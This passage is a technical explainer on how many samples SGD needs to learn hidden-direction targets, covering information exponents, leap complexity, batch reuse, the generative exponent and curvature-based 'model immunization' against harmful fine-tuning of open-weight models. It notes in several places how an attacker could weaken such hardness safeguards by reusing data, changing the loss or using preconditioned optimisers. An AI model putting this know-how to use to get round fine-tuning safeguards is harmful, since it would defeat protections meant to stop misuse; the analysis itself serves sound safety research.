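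The theorems also assume that the starting overlap is positive. For k = 1, a slightly negative start does little harm, because the slope near m = 0 is positive and the overlap passes through zero. For even k, the sign makes no difference, because the solutions u and −u are equally good at the degree that matters. For odd k ≥ 3, the slope vanishes at m = 0, so a neuron with a negative overlap moves towards zero and gets stuck near it. About half of random starts therefore fail. A network with many neurons avoids the problem, since some of them will start with a positive overlap.

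Once the overlap reaches a fixed size such as 0.5, the remaining descent takes only about d more samples for any k. Ben Arous and colleagues tested this with d = 3,000. From random starts, they trained a z² neuron on 300,000 samples and a z³ − 3z neuron on 90 million, and both runs used nearly all of their samples searching for a noticeable overlap. Both neurons converged quickly when started at an overlap of 0.5. The hardness guarantee therefore holds only if the initial weights contain almost no information about u.

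Much of the difficulty comes from the algorithm. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), the information-theoretic limit is on the order of d samples, and the lower bound for algorithms restricted to correlational statistical queries is d^(k/2). With d = 1,000 and k = 4, the information-theoretic limit is about a thousand samples and the lower bound for correlational queries is about a million, while online SGD needs about a billion.

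### How fragile the exponent is

The information exponent depends on some coefficients being exactly zero, and there is no particular reason to expect this in natural targets. Suppose f is h₄ plus a small linear term εh₁, and the neuron uses the same f. The slope is then 2ε² + 8m³. At the starting overlap for d = 1,000, the two parts are equal when ε is about 0.011. A linear term 1% the size of the main term therefore roughly doubles the initial speed, and one 10% the size multiplies it by 80.

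Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, trained a five-layer network with d = 500. The loss stayed on a plateau when the target was He₃(x₁), but did not get stuck when a full-sized linear term was added to make the target He₁(x₁) + He₃(x₁).

The data distribution matters for the same reason. If u·x has mean μ instead of 0, the target He₄ becomes He₄(z + μ), which contains the linear term 4μ³z. Shifting the inputs can therefore lower the target's exponent from 4 to 1. The theorems also assume independent examples from a fixed distribution. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a setting where the data distribution changes during learning, and finds that the information exponent no longer indicates how well SGD does.

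A mismatch between the neuron and the target can make learning harder or impossible. If the neuron's activation function has Hermite coefficients b_j, the part of the loss that depends on m is −2(c₁b₁m + c₂b₂m² + …), so a degree helps only if both functions contain it. Ben Arous and colleagues work through several cases:

- If the target is z² − 1 and the neuron is linear, the two have no degree in common. The average loss is the same everywhere, and w wanders around indefinitely.
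- If the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, SGD soon finds a noticeable overlap but then stays at m = 1/√2, or about 0.71.
- If the coefficients have opposite signs at the lowest shared degree (2 in their example), m = 0 is a local minimum, and SGD does not leave it in polynomial time.

In this simple model, the difficulty depends on both the target and the network. A bound stated in terms of the target alone has to assume that the network contains the degrees the target needs.

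### Targets that SGD can learn in steps

When a target depends on several coordinates, learning its easy parts can make the others easier to learn. For example, the targets x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, again with random ±1 inputs, depend on the same three unknown bits. Any linear method, which fits a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, needs on the order of d³ samples for either target. A network trained by SGD can learn the sum far faster than the product.

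While the network's output is still close to zero, weight i of a neuron σ(w·x) grows in proportion to the average of (target)·xᵢ·σ′(w·x), where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, the growth of weight 1 depends on the average of x₂x₃σ′(w·x), which is roughly proportional to w₂w₃ for small weights. Both w₂ and w₃ start at about d^(−1/2), so the growth rate is about 1/d, or 0.001 for d = 1,000. The same holds for weights 2 and 3. If the three weights are equal, their common value grows in proportion to its own square, as in the single-index equation with k = 3.

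The linear term in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ makes the first weight, w₁, grow at a constant rate from the first step. Once w₁ is large, the term x₁x₂ makes w₂ grow at a rate that is proportional to w₁ and no longer shrinks with d. Once w₂ is also large, the term x₁x₂x₃ does the same for w₃. SGD can therefore find the three bits one after another.

The leap complexity of a target measures how far it can be learned in this way. If we write the target as a sum of products of inputs and take the products in some order, each one introduces some number of new coordinates, possibly zero. The leap is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes the largest as small as possible. The sum above has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. With Gaussian inputs, the products are of Hermite polynomials, and each new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial.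 For a target with only one relevant coordinate, the leap equals the information exponent.

With more coordinates, the information exponent and the leap can differ. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ has information exponent 1 because it has a linear term, but its leap is 4. The exponent describes only how SGD leaves its starting point, while the leap covers the whole training run.

### What is proved about the leap

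Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that leap 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning with a number of samples proportional to d. They studied very wide two-layer networks in the mean-field regime, where an equation for the distribution of the neurons' weights replaces the individual neurons. In this equation, the initial weights on the relevant bits approach zero as d grows. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, weights 2 and 3 grow at a rate proportional to the weights themselves, so if they start at exactly zero they stay there.

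In a real network these weights start near d^(−1/2) and grow exponentially, which takes about log d time. The impossibility result for leap 2 may therefore reflect only a logarithmic factor. The gap is much larger for leap 3 and above.

Leap 1 is only nearly sufficient because symmetry in the target can prevent the network from learning it. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, swapping bits 1 and 2 and bits 3 and 4 leaves the target unchanged. In the limiting equation, the weights on bits 1 and 2 therefore stay equal, and the network gives x₂x₃ the same coefficient as x₁x₃, even though x₂x₃ is not in the target. Abbe and colleagues show that almost every choice of coefficients avoids such failures. Their main theorem uses an activation function that equals (1 + z)^L near zero, with L = 2^(8P) for P relevant bits. For three bits, L is about 17 million. They also extend the result to other activation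 functions, and for plain staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ they need only a smooth function with nonzero derivatives at zero.

In 2023 the same three researchers conjectured a formula for every leap. It applies to fully connected networks of polynomial size whose initial weights favour no direction, trained by online SGD on the squared loss, when the target depends on a fixed number of coordinates. They conjectured that, up to logarithmic factors, d^max(Leap−1, 1) steps are necessary and sufficient to reach a given accuracy. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so the total time is d^max(Leap, 2). The conjecture allows exceptions for special coefficients, as in the symmetric example. For targets on six bits with d = 1,000, the formula gives the following numbers of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

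| Target | Leap | Steps | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 10³ |

Adding the single term x₁x₂x₃ to the labels makes the problem a billion times easier. Anyone relying on a large leap as a barrier would therefore have to show that the training signal contains no such intermediate term.

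Abbe and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for two-layer networks and Gaussian inputs, with several changes to ordinary training. They train the first layer with the output weights fixed at tiny values, then train the output weights. The tiny output weights keep the neurons from influencing one another, so the argument about drift and noise applies to each neuron separately. But they also keep the network from fitting the target during the first phase, and the relevant weights would grow without limit. The algorithm therefore caps large weights and rescales the small ones after every step. The proof also requires that the activation function be smooth, with nonzero Hermite coefficients up to the degree of the target, and that the relevant directions be individual input coordinates.

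With these changes, the relevant first-layer weights of neurons with the right initial signs reach the cap within d^(Leap−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for targets made of nested products that each add at least two to the count. The proof that the complete network then fits the target covers fewer cases: a product of D coordinates, He_D of one coordinate, and, with a specially chosen activation function, sums of nested products.

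The lower bounds in the same work do not quite match the conjecture either. For algorithms restricted to correlational statistical queries, the proved lower bound on complexity is d^Leap for ±1 inputs but only d^(Leap/2) for Gaussian inputs. Neither result applies directly to SGD on single examples. Barzilai and Shamir's bound does, but it uses the information exponent, so it gives a lower bound of only about d steps for a target like x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅.

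The leap of a Gaussian target can also depend on the choice of axes. In the original coordinates, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has leap 1. Along the rotated axes v₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the same function is √2·v₁ + (v₁² − v₂²)/2. Here v₂ appears only as a square, so the leap is 2. A network whose initial weights have no preferred direction can't benefit from the more convenient axes, so Abbe and colleagues take the largest leap over all rotations as the right measure.

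### Long plateaus and sudden drops

If a target has several leaps, the theory predicts a loss curve with several plateaus. On each plateau, the network has fitted the terms it can reach and is near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The weights on the next group of coordinates grow slowly until they are large enough for the network to fit a new term. The loss then drops quickly, and the next plateau begins. Researchers call this path saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

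Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this on the sum of x₁, x₁⋯x₅, x₁⋯x₉ and x₁⋯x₁₄, with d = 100 input bits and 300 neurons. They trained both layers together, without caps or rescaling. The four terms are orthogonal and have average square 1, so a network that outputs zero has a mean squared error of 4, and learning each term lowers the error by 1. SGD learned the terms in order, after plateaus that they describe as lasting roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, in line with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. One value of d can't establish an exponent, but they also trained five-layer networks on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁⋯x₆ with 50 to 400 input bits, and the plateaus took up a larger share of the run as d increased.

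Networks trained faster in the experiments than the proof guarantees. If the learning rate is constant and the largest leap is D, the proof gives d^((ℓ+D)/2−1) steps for a leap of size ℓ. For a leap of 2 followed by one of 4, the first leap would take d² steps instead of d. The proof gives the shorter time only if the learning rate changes during training and the leaps get larger. In the experiments, networks with a constant learning rate seemed to need only d^(ℓ−1) steps for each leap, and Abbe and colleagues do not know why. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics for linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, but calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem.

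A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a target cannot be learned. In the single-index example with k = 4, the drop in loss is proportional to m⁴, so when the overlap m reaches 0.32, after 99% of the training time, the loss has fallen by only 1%. A network stopped before the loss drops can also have learned nothing useful. For a single product, Abbe and colleagues prove that if training of a small network's first layer stops early by a sufficiently large logarithmic factor, no choice of output weights does more than negligibly better than outputting zero.

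A plateau also doesn't show that a drop is coming. The linear neuron trained to fit z² − 1 has a flat loss curve too, and it never learns anything. Even when a drop is certain, its timing is hard to predict. With k = 4 and no sampling noise, the wait is proportional to 1/m₀², where m₀ is the starting overlap. The starting overlap of a random neuron is roughly Gaussian, and its size at the upper quartile is about 3.6 times that at the lower quartile, so the corresponding waits differ by a factor of about 13. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a million steps and sees no improvement on some task has learned little about what another million steps would do.

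The same kind of transition can occur while the loss falls smoothly. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that are sums of many single-index terms with perpendicular directions and different weights. It proves that when both layers are trained at once, SGD learns each direction abruptly, after a long wait inversely proportional to the term's weight. The total number of samples is d^(k−1) times a polynomial in the number of terms. The theorem requires an even activation function with information exponent above 2 and far fewer terms than input dimensions.

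If the p-th term has weight proportional to 1/p, SGD learns it at a time proportional to p, and learning it lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to 1/p². After the first n terms, the remaining error is about proportional to 1/n, so the total loss at time t falls like 1/t, without visible steps. The network learns the thousandth term almost all at once, but this lowers the remaining loss by only about 0.1%. To notice the change, a developer would need a test aimed at that particular term.

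## How small changes to the algorithm alter the bounds

The lower bound of d^(k−1) samples for a single-index target with information exponent k applies to SGD that uses each example once. With k = 4 and d = 1,000, the bound is about a billion samples. Modest changes to the procedure reduce the number to about a million, or to several thousand, for the same target and inputs.

### Averaging over nearby weights

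*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) changes only the loss. It replaces the loss at w with the average loss over the points (w + λz)/√(1 + λ²), where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w and λ controls how far the points are from w. Averaging weakens the useful part of the gradient, but it weakens the noise much more.

Suppose the target is h₄(u·x) and the loss is minus the label times the output. The part of the loss that depends on the overlap m = w·u is then −m⁴. The squared overlap of z with u is 1/d on average, so smoothing replaces m⁴ by approximately

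(m⁴ + 6m²λ²/d + 3λ⁴/d²)/(1 + λ²)².

The slope of the middle term is proportional to m, as it would be for a target with exponent 2, instead of m³. With d = 1,000, λ = d^(1/4) ≈ 5.6 and a starting overlap of 0.032, the useful slope is about 11 times smaller than without smoothing. But the noise is about 1,000 times smaller, because the outputs of nearby neurons on a single example largely cancel. A larger learning rate can make up for the smaller slope.

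With this λ, Damian and colleagues proved that about d^(k/2) samples are enough for k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary SGD needs only about d samples for k = 1 or 2, so the general formula is d^max(k/2, 1). This rate matches the lower bound for correlational statistical queries. The theorem assumes that the learner knows f and that the starting overlap is positive.

The idea of smoothing came partly from ordinary SGD. Over short periods, sampling noise makes the weights wander around a point, so their longer-term movement follows a gradient averaged over the neighbourhood. However, the theorem covers only deliberate smoothing and does not show that this wandering ever reduces the number of samples ordinary SGD needs.

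### Using a batch twice

Repeating examples has a larger effect. The label appears in the gradient of the squared loss on one example only as a multiplier of a function of the input, so the gradient averaged over fresh data is the answer to a correlational query. This is no longer true when SGD takes a second step on the same example.

Consider a neuron σ(w·x) whose weights start at zero, again with a loss of minus the label times the output. A step on the example (x, y) changes the weights to ησ′(0)y·x. If the neuron now receives the same x, its weighted input is ησ′(0)|x|²y. Since |x|² is close to d, a learning rate of c/d makes this about cσ′(0)y, which is a fixed multiple of the label. The second step therefore adds

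η·y·σ′(cσ′(0)y)·x

to the weights. Expanding σ′ as a power series gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on. The update thus contains correlations between the input and powers of the label, although nobody changed the loss.

The label y = He₃(z), where z = u·x, has information exponent 3. But the average of y³z is 324, so the cubed label has exponent 1. If SGD can use the cubed label, it needs on the order of d samples instead of d².

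Dandi, Troiani and colleagues analysed this effect in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), for batches whose size is proportional to d. After the first step on a He₃ target, the weights have no noticeable overlap with u, but the neuron's input on each training example has shifted by an amount that depends on that example's label, plus random contributions from the other examples. A second step can use this shift only if it reuses the same batch. Dandi and colleagues proved that, for suitable smooth activation functions, two steps are enough to find every direction that has a linear correlation with some polynomial of the label.

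In experiments with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, a single ReLU neuron learned the direction of a He₃ target in two steps when both steps used the same batch, but did not learn it when each step used a new batch.

Two steps are not enough if the target is even, like He₄. Any function of an even label is also even, so it has no linear correlation with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps on such a batch finds the direction, however large d is, and their experiments with He₄ are consistent with this. But the squared label has information exponent 2, so training on it takes time proportional to log d, which grows slowly but without limit as d increases.

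*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to every polynomial f. It proved that some power of the label always has information exponent at most 2, and exponent 1 if f is not even. A two-layer network that takes two steps on each batch can therefore reach a low error with a number of samples equal to d times a power of log d. Both results on batch reuse disprove a 2023 conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that reusing examples could lower the number of samples only to about d^(Leap/2), the limit for correlational queries.

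For the target He₄ with d = 1,000, the three versions of SGD compare as follows.

| Training method | Samples needed | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD on a smoothed loss | d² | 1,000,000 |
| SGD with two steps per batch | d·log d | 7,000 |

The table leaves out constants and, in the first two rows, logarithmic factors. The last row covers only the search for the direction. The complete guarantee has further logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial, so the actual number could be far above 7,000, but it grows much more slowly with d than the numbers in the other rows.

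Lee and colleagues proved their result for a modified training procedure that trains the two layers separately and gives each neuron its own polynomial activation function with random coefficients. After every two steps, the weights move only a small part of the way to their new position. This is necessary because the useful term can contain a high power of the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate would therefore shrink that term faster than the error from scaling w back to length 1. Taking a fraction of the combined step instead shrinks the error faster than the useful term.

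Reusing data also seems to help in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on a He₃ target for 16,384 steps, using the same batch throughout. The network reached low test error when the number of examples was roughly proportional to d. Online SGD with batches of eight produced no noticeable overlap with the target direction, even with on the order of d² examples.

### The generative exponent

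A bound that still holds when the algorithm transforms the labels must use a different measure of difficulty. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent k*, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce, so it is never larger than the information exponent for the original label. The Hermite polynomial He_k has information exponent k, but its generative exponent is at most 2 for every k.

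Equivalently, the generative exponent k* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of h_k(z) over all inputs with the same label depends on that label. If y = z², then z and −z are equally likely given the label, so the average of z is always zero. The average of z² − 1 is y − 1, which does depend on the label, so k* = 2.

Some functions, such as z²·exp(−z²) with information exponent 4, have a high exponent that no transformation of the label can lower. Nearly every label of this target comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probability of each value is inversely proportional to its distance from 1, so the average of z² − 1 is zero for every label. Since the target is also even, its generative exponent is 4. One-pass SGD needs about d³ samples for both this target and He₄, but reusing batches improves the guarantee only for He₄.

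Transforming the label also doesn't help if it has only two values, because any function of a label y = ±1 has the form a + by, so the two exponents are equal. This applies to parities and any other target with yes-or-no labels.

Polynomial-time algorithms based on statistical queries need at least about d^max(1, k*/2) samples, where k* is the generative exponent, and a specially designed algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Lee and colleagues proved that SGD with reused batches can succeed with about d^max(k*−1, 1) samples, which is a higher bound when k* is above 2. This is the one-pass formula with the generative exponent in place of the information exponent.

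*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extended the definition to targets with several hidden directions. A learner that has found some of the directions can treat the input's components along them as part of the label. It then looks for the lowest degree at which this larger label gives information about the remaining directions, adds the directions found at that degree, and repeats until none remain. The generative leap is the highest degree needed in this process, and it is never larger than the ordinary leap measured without a preferred choice of axes.

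For Gaussian inputs, the target x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. Its squared label is correlated with x₁² − 1, and likewise for the other two coordinates, so its generative leap is only 2. With ±1 inputs, the squared label would always be 1, so it would provide no information.

If k* is the generative leap, about d^max(1, k*/2) samples are again sufficient, though for a purpose-built algorithm rather than SGD. Algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, a class that theorists use as a stand-in for efficient algorithms, need at least about that many. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that even when the generative exponent is low, efficient algorithms can need far more samples than the information-theoretic limit if the labels are very noisy.

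Changing the loss function can also transform the label. With the absolute error |p(x) − y|, the gradient contains the sign of y − p(x), which is close to the sign of y while the output is small. The average product of z and the sign of He₃(z) is about −0.44, so the sign of He₃(z) has information exponent 1. Switching from squared to absolute error therefore removes the barrier for this target, even if SGD never repeats an example. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro proved a general result of this type for targets that depend on only a few coordinates, according to Damian, Lee and Bruna.

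### Networks that emulate other algorithms

The choice of network can have an even larger effect. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. For any such learning problem, they build a network of polynomial size with special initial weights that do not depend on which target is correct. When SGD trains this network on one example at a time, the updates store the data in the weights and run the polynomial-time algorithm, which for parities can be Gaussian elimination.

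The construction needs fairly precise gradients, but it tolerates a small amount of added noise. It stops working with large batches. Abbe and Sandon derive a lower bound on the error rate of noisy gradient descent,

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/s)·(1/B + C)^(1/4),

where B is the batch size and s is the size of the added noise. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which for parities is about 1 divided by the number of possible sets. J adds up the sizes of the gradient steps during training on random labels. With 10 secret bits among 100, and J equal to s, a batch of one million gives an error of at least 47%, which is close to guessing. With a batch of one, the right-hand side is negative and the bound says nothing.

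If some efficient algorithm can learn a target, a hardness guarantee for that target therefore cannot cover every architecture and every choice of initial weights. It has to exclude this construction, for example by requiring random initial weights, large batches or enough added noise. Cryptographic hardness avoids the problem because it applies to every efficient algorithm. The construction has little practical value for an attacker, who could more simply run the other algorithm directly. It matters because a hardness guarantee that excludes it must rely on something that distinguishes ordinary networks from it.

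Abbe and Sandon conjecture that polynomial-time training from random initial weights fails, even without added noise, if the target's average squared correlation with a random network shrinks faster than any power of the input size.

### Where statistical queries are too pessimistic

Barzilai and Shamir aimed to prove bounds for ordinary networks trained with SGD's actual noise. Unlike the worst-case errors of the statistical query model, this noise averages to zero. It also differs in size between directions and changes as the weights change.

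A simple example shows how much small changes to the algorithm can matter. Suppose the label is one of the d input bits, and the learner has to find which one. If d is one million, 30 examples are almost certainly enough. SGD on a suitable two-layer network needs only about log d steps.

Barzilai and Shamir compare this with a version of the statistical query model in which each answer is a vector, such as a gradient, with an error of length at most τ. The obvious query is the average of y·x/√d. The correct answer is 1/√d at the relevant bit and zero elsewhere, so its length is 1/√d, and if τ is larger than that, the answer returned can be all zeros. They prove that an algorithm needs at least τ²d/2 queries, which predicts a sample size that grows as a power of d. With real samples, the errors are spread over all the coordinates instead of concentrating on the relevant one, so the bit is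 easy to find.

Earlier work contains two similar examples. In the first, the learner must find a vector v from d × d matrices of Gaussian noise with a hidden pattern vvᵀ added. A statistical query bound predicts that this takes about d² samples, but gradient methods need only about d. In the second, the learner must estimate the average of random matrices. The statistical query bound predicts that the number of samples needed is a power of d, but about log d are enough. A safeguard based on such a bound would therefore be weaker than it appears.

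### A random walk that stays out of alignment

Barzilai and Shamir's theorem covers networks that use the input x only through Wx, where W is the first layer's weight matrix. The later layers can have any form that meets the theorem's conditions, and any method can train them. The target depends on the input through p hidden directions. SGD updates W using one new example per step, without rescaling the weights.

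The proof tracks the alignment ρ, the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspace of input directions that the first layer uses and the subspace that the target uses. For one neuron with weight vector w and one hidden direction u, ρ is the size of the overlap between w and u divided by the length of w. When ρ is small, the network receives almost no information relevant to the target, so the population gradient is small. Let ψ(ρ) be an upper bound on the size of this gradient.

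Each SGD step changes the weights of a single neuron by −ηa·x, where a is the derivative of the loss with respect to w·x. If a were constant and the inputs were Gaussian, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their alignment with u would stay around 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. But a depends on the current example and all the earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the weights still behave roughly like a random walk if the values of a are not too uneven.

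The reason is that noise lengthens w in all d directions at once. After T steps, the length of w is at least about η√(dT) times the typical size of a, while the noise along the single direction u is at most about η√T times the largest possible size of a. The noise along u divided by the length of w is therefore at most about 1/√d times the ratio of a's largest possible size to its typical size.

The gradient condition number κ_T measures how uneven the gradients are for a first layer with m neurons. It equals G² divided by the smallest average squared gradient in any direction at any step up to T, where G is the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to Wx. If κ_T is large, a few rare examples may move the weights much more than typical ones, and the comparison with a random walk no longer holds.

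The sample bound follows from comparing signal with noise. Over T steps, the population gradient moves the weights towards the hidden directions by at most about ηTψ, while noise moves them by about η√T. The noise is larger as long as T is below about 1/ψ². For a target with information exponent k, ψ is roughly ρ^(k−1), so setting ρ to 1/√d gives a limit of about d^(k−1) steps.

### What the theorem rules out

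For two-layer networks and Gaussian inputs, Barzilai and Shamir proved that SGD needs at least d^max(k−1, 1) samples to learn bounded single-index targets, up to logarithmic factors. Their result holds for learning rates up to about d^(−1/2), while the corresponding result of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath requires a learning rate of at most about d^(−k/2) for k ≥ 3. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, these limits are about 0.03 and 0.000001, so Barzilai and Shamir's theorem covers a much more realistic range.

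A similar bound holds for several hidden directions and deeper networks. For example, if the target is a product of p bounded functions with mean zero, each applied to a different one of p mutually perpendicular directions, training takes about d^max(p−1, 1) samples. But the bound is weaker for wide networks and large κ_T, and it requires more inputs than about the square of the first layer's width. A first layer with 1,000 neurons would need more than about a million inputs, even without the other factors in the condition. For two-layer networks and single-index targets, the width can be any fixed power of d.

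Periodic targets are much harder. If the label is sin(u·x), where u has length √d, it oscillates so fast along the hidden direction u that its correlation with any function not aligned with u averages out to almost zero. With a learning rate of at most 1/d, the loss of a two-layer network stays extremely close to its starting value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps, with high probability. SGD at these learning rates therefore cannot learn the target in a polynomial number of steps, even if the neurons use the sine function, although other efficient methods can.

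For d = 1,000, this target's linear correlation with the hidden direction is only about 2 × 10⁻²¹⁶, even though its information exponent is 1, which normally makes a target easy to learn. A low information exponent therefore doesn't show that a target is practical to learn.

The bound is weaker at moderate sizes. For d = 1,000, exp(d^(1/3)) is only about 22,000 steps, and the theorem allows a failure probability of up to 9% for a network with 1,000 neurons. For d = 1,000,000, the bound is about 10⁴³ steps. The exponent 1/3 could be replaced by any number below 1/2, and a larger exponent would strengthen the bound, but the theorem holds only for d above an unspecified threshold.

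### Which assumptions can be checked in advance

A developer who wants to rely on one of these bounds would have to check several conditions before training.

| Condition | Can a developer check it before training? |
|---|---|
| The first layer starts with independent random weights | Yes, but a pretrained model does not meet it |
| The inputs are Gaussian | Only approximately, by testing the data |
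| The loss is minus the label times the output | Yes, but most training uses other losses |
| The learning rate is below a given limit | Only in order of magnitude, because the constants are unspecified |
| The target has a high information exponent | Only if its form is known |
| κ_T stays moderate | For two-layer networks, yes; for deeper ones, not in general |

The general theorem allows other losses and input distributions, including random ±1 bits, but applying it requires first finding ψ for each case. Barzilai and Shamir prove the theorem only for a batch size of one, but they expect larger batches to leave the number of samples unchanged.

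The condition on κ_T is harder to guarantee. For two-layer networks with common activation functions, Barzilai and Shamir prove an upper bound on κ_T for the whole run. For deeper networks, the theorem assumes that κ_T is below a chosen value. They consider this reasonable because κ_T depends on the m inputs to the first layer's neurons and not directly on d, and because techniques such as batch normalisation keep gradients well behaved. But κ_T is by definition infinite if even one first-layer neuron has zero gradient on every example, which can happen in ReLU networks.

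Similarly, the network that Abbe and Sandon built to learn parities has an infinite κ_T because the gradients of some of its neurons vanish during training. The theorem therefore correctly excludes it. Barzilai and Shamir do not know whether κ_T is large only in artificial networks like this one. A developer could estimate κ_T while training a deep network, but the estimate would not guarantee anything about the run in advance, and it would not apply to an attacker's run.

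The bounds also require a new, independent example at every step. A developer can limit her own run to one pass through the data, but an attacker can repeat the data. Even a single pass may not meet the requirement, because Dandi and colleagues point out that real datasets contain many similar examples, so a network may effectively see the same one several times. They expect one-pass training to behave like training with reused batches in that case, but give only an informal argument for this.

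## Curvature, learning rate and attempts to make fine-tuning slow

The sample bounds above assume random initial weights, but uneven curvature can slow gradient descent from any starting point, including a pretrained model. Some researchers have therefore tried to build such curvature into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to make harmful fine-tuning too slow to be worthwhile.

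### Learning speed near a minimum

Close to a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and its shape depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions that gradient descent treats independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature in its direction. If the weights are a distance e from the minimum along one of these directions, that direction contributes λe²/2 to the loss and has slope λe. A step with learning rate η therefore changes e to

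e − ηλe = (1 − ηλ)e.

Each step multiplies the error in each direction by a constant factor, 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, the factor is below −1, so the step overshoots and the error grows. All directions share one learning rate, so it must be less than 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose the steepest direction has λ_max = 100, and the target behaviour depends on a direction with λ = 0.01. A learning rate of 0.01 removes the error in the steep direction in one step, but it multiplies the error in the flat direction by only 0.9999 per step. Cutting that error a hundredfold takes ln(100)/0.0001, or about 46,000 steps. The highest stable learning rate, just under 0.02, would roughly halve the number of steps. A learning rate of 1 would reduce it to about 460, but the error in the steep direction would grow 99-fold at every step.

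This count is exact, so it is a hardness guarantee for gradient descent with a fixed learning rate on a quadratic loss. Small changes to the algorithm weaken the guarantee. For example, gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, needs only a few hundred steps in this example if its settings are right.

Preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step, can remove the delay. If the matrix is the inverse of the Hessian, it turns each slope λe into e, so the error in every direction is multiplied by 1 − η at each step. With η = 1 this is Newton's method, which reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step. But the Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical optimisers use approximations. Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size.

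Scaling each weight separately helps only if the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. For example, the Hessian for two weights could have 50.005 in both diagonal entries and 49.995 in both off-diagonal entries. The eigenvalues are again 100 and 0.01, but the steep direction changes both weights equally and the flat one changes them by opposite amounts. Both weights have the same curvature on their own, so scaling them separately doesn't help.

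### Whole networks

The same calculation applies to a neural network if its weights move so little during training that its output is almost linear in them. With a loss of half the summed squared errors, the list r of errors on the training examples then follows dr/dt = −Kr. Each entry of the matrix K, called the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of the output's gradients on two examples. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) credits Jacot and colleagues (2018) with this theory, which also establishes when the linear approximation is valid. An error pattern that is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). The nonzero eigenvalues of K are also those of the linearised model's Hessian.

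K stays fixed in this approximation, so the network behaves like a linear method with features chosen in advance and can't learn a staircase target in the step-by-step way described earlier.

Deep linear networks show what can happen when the weights move further. They multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, with no activation functions between them. The output is linear in the input but not in the weights, so the curvature changes during training. Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for these networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). They found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss, and faster convergence from pretrained weights than from random ones.

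The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the solution using the singular value decomposition. This decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. A deep linear network learns the modes of the input-output correlation matrix one after another.

With two layers, uncorrelated inputs and small balanced weights, the learned strength a of a mode with singular value s follows da/dt = a(s − a), in suitable units of time. This is the same equation that Gissin and colleagues give for depth 2. Starting from a = 0.001, a mode with s = 1 takes 6.9 units of time to reach half its final strength, and a mode with s = 0.1 takes 46. A weak correlation in the data can therefore delay learning even if no steep direction limits the learning rate.

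### Raising the curvature on purpose

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) proposed using curvature as a safeguard. The condition number of a Hessian is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which is 10,000 in the example above. They aim to pretrain a model so that this ratio is large for a harmful task while the model remains useful for other tasks. Their analysis covers only linear models, whose Hessian depends on the training inputs and can therefore differ between tasks, but they also tested the method on deep networks.

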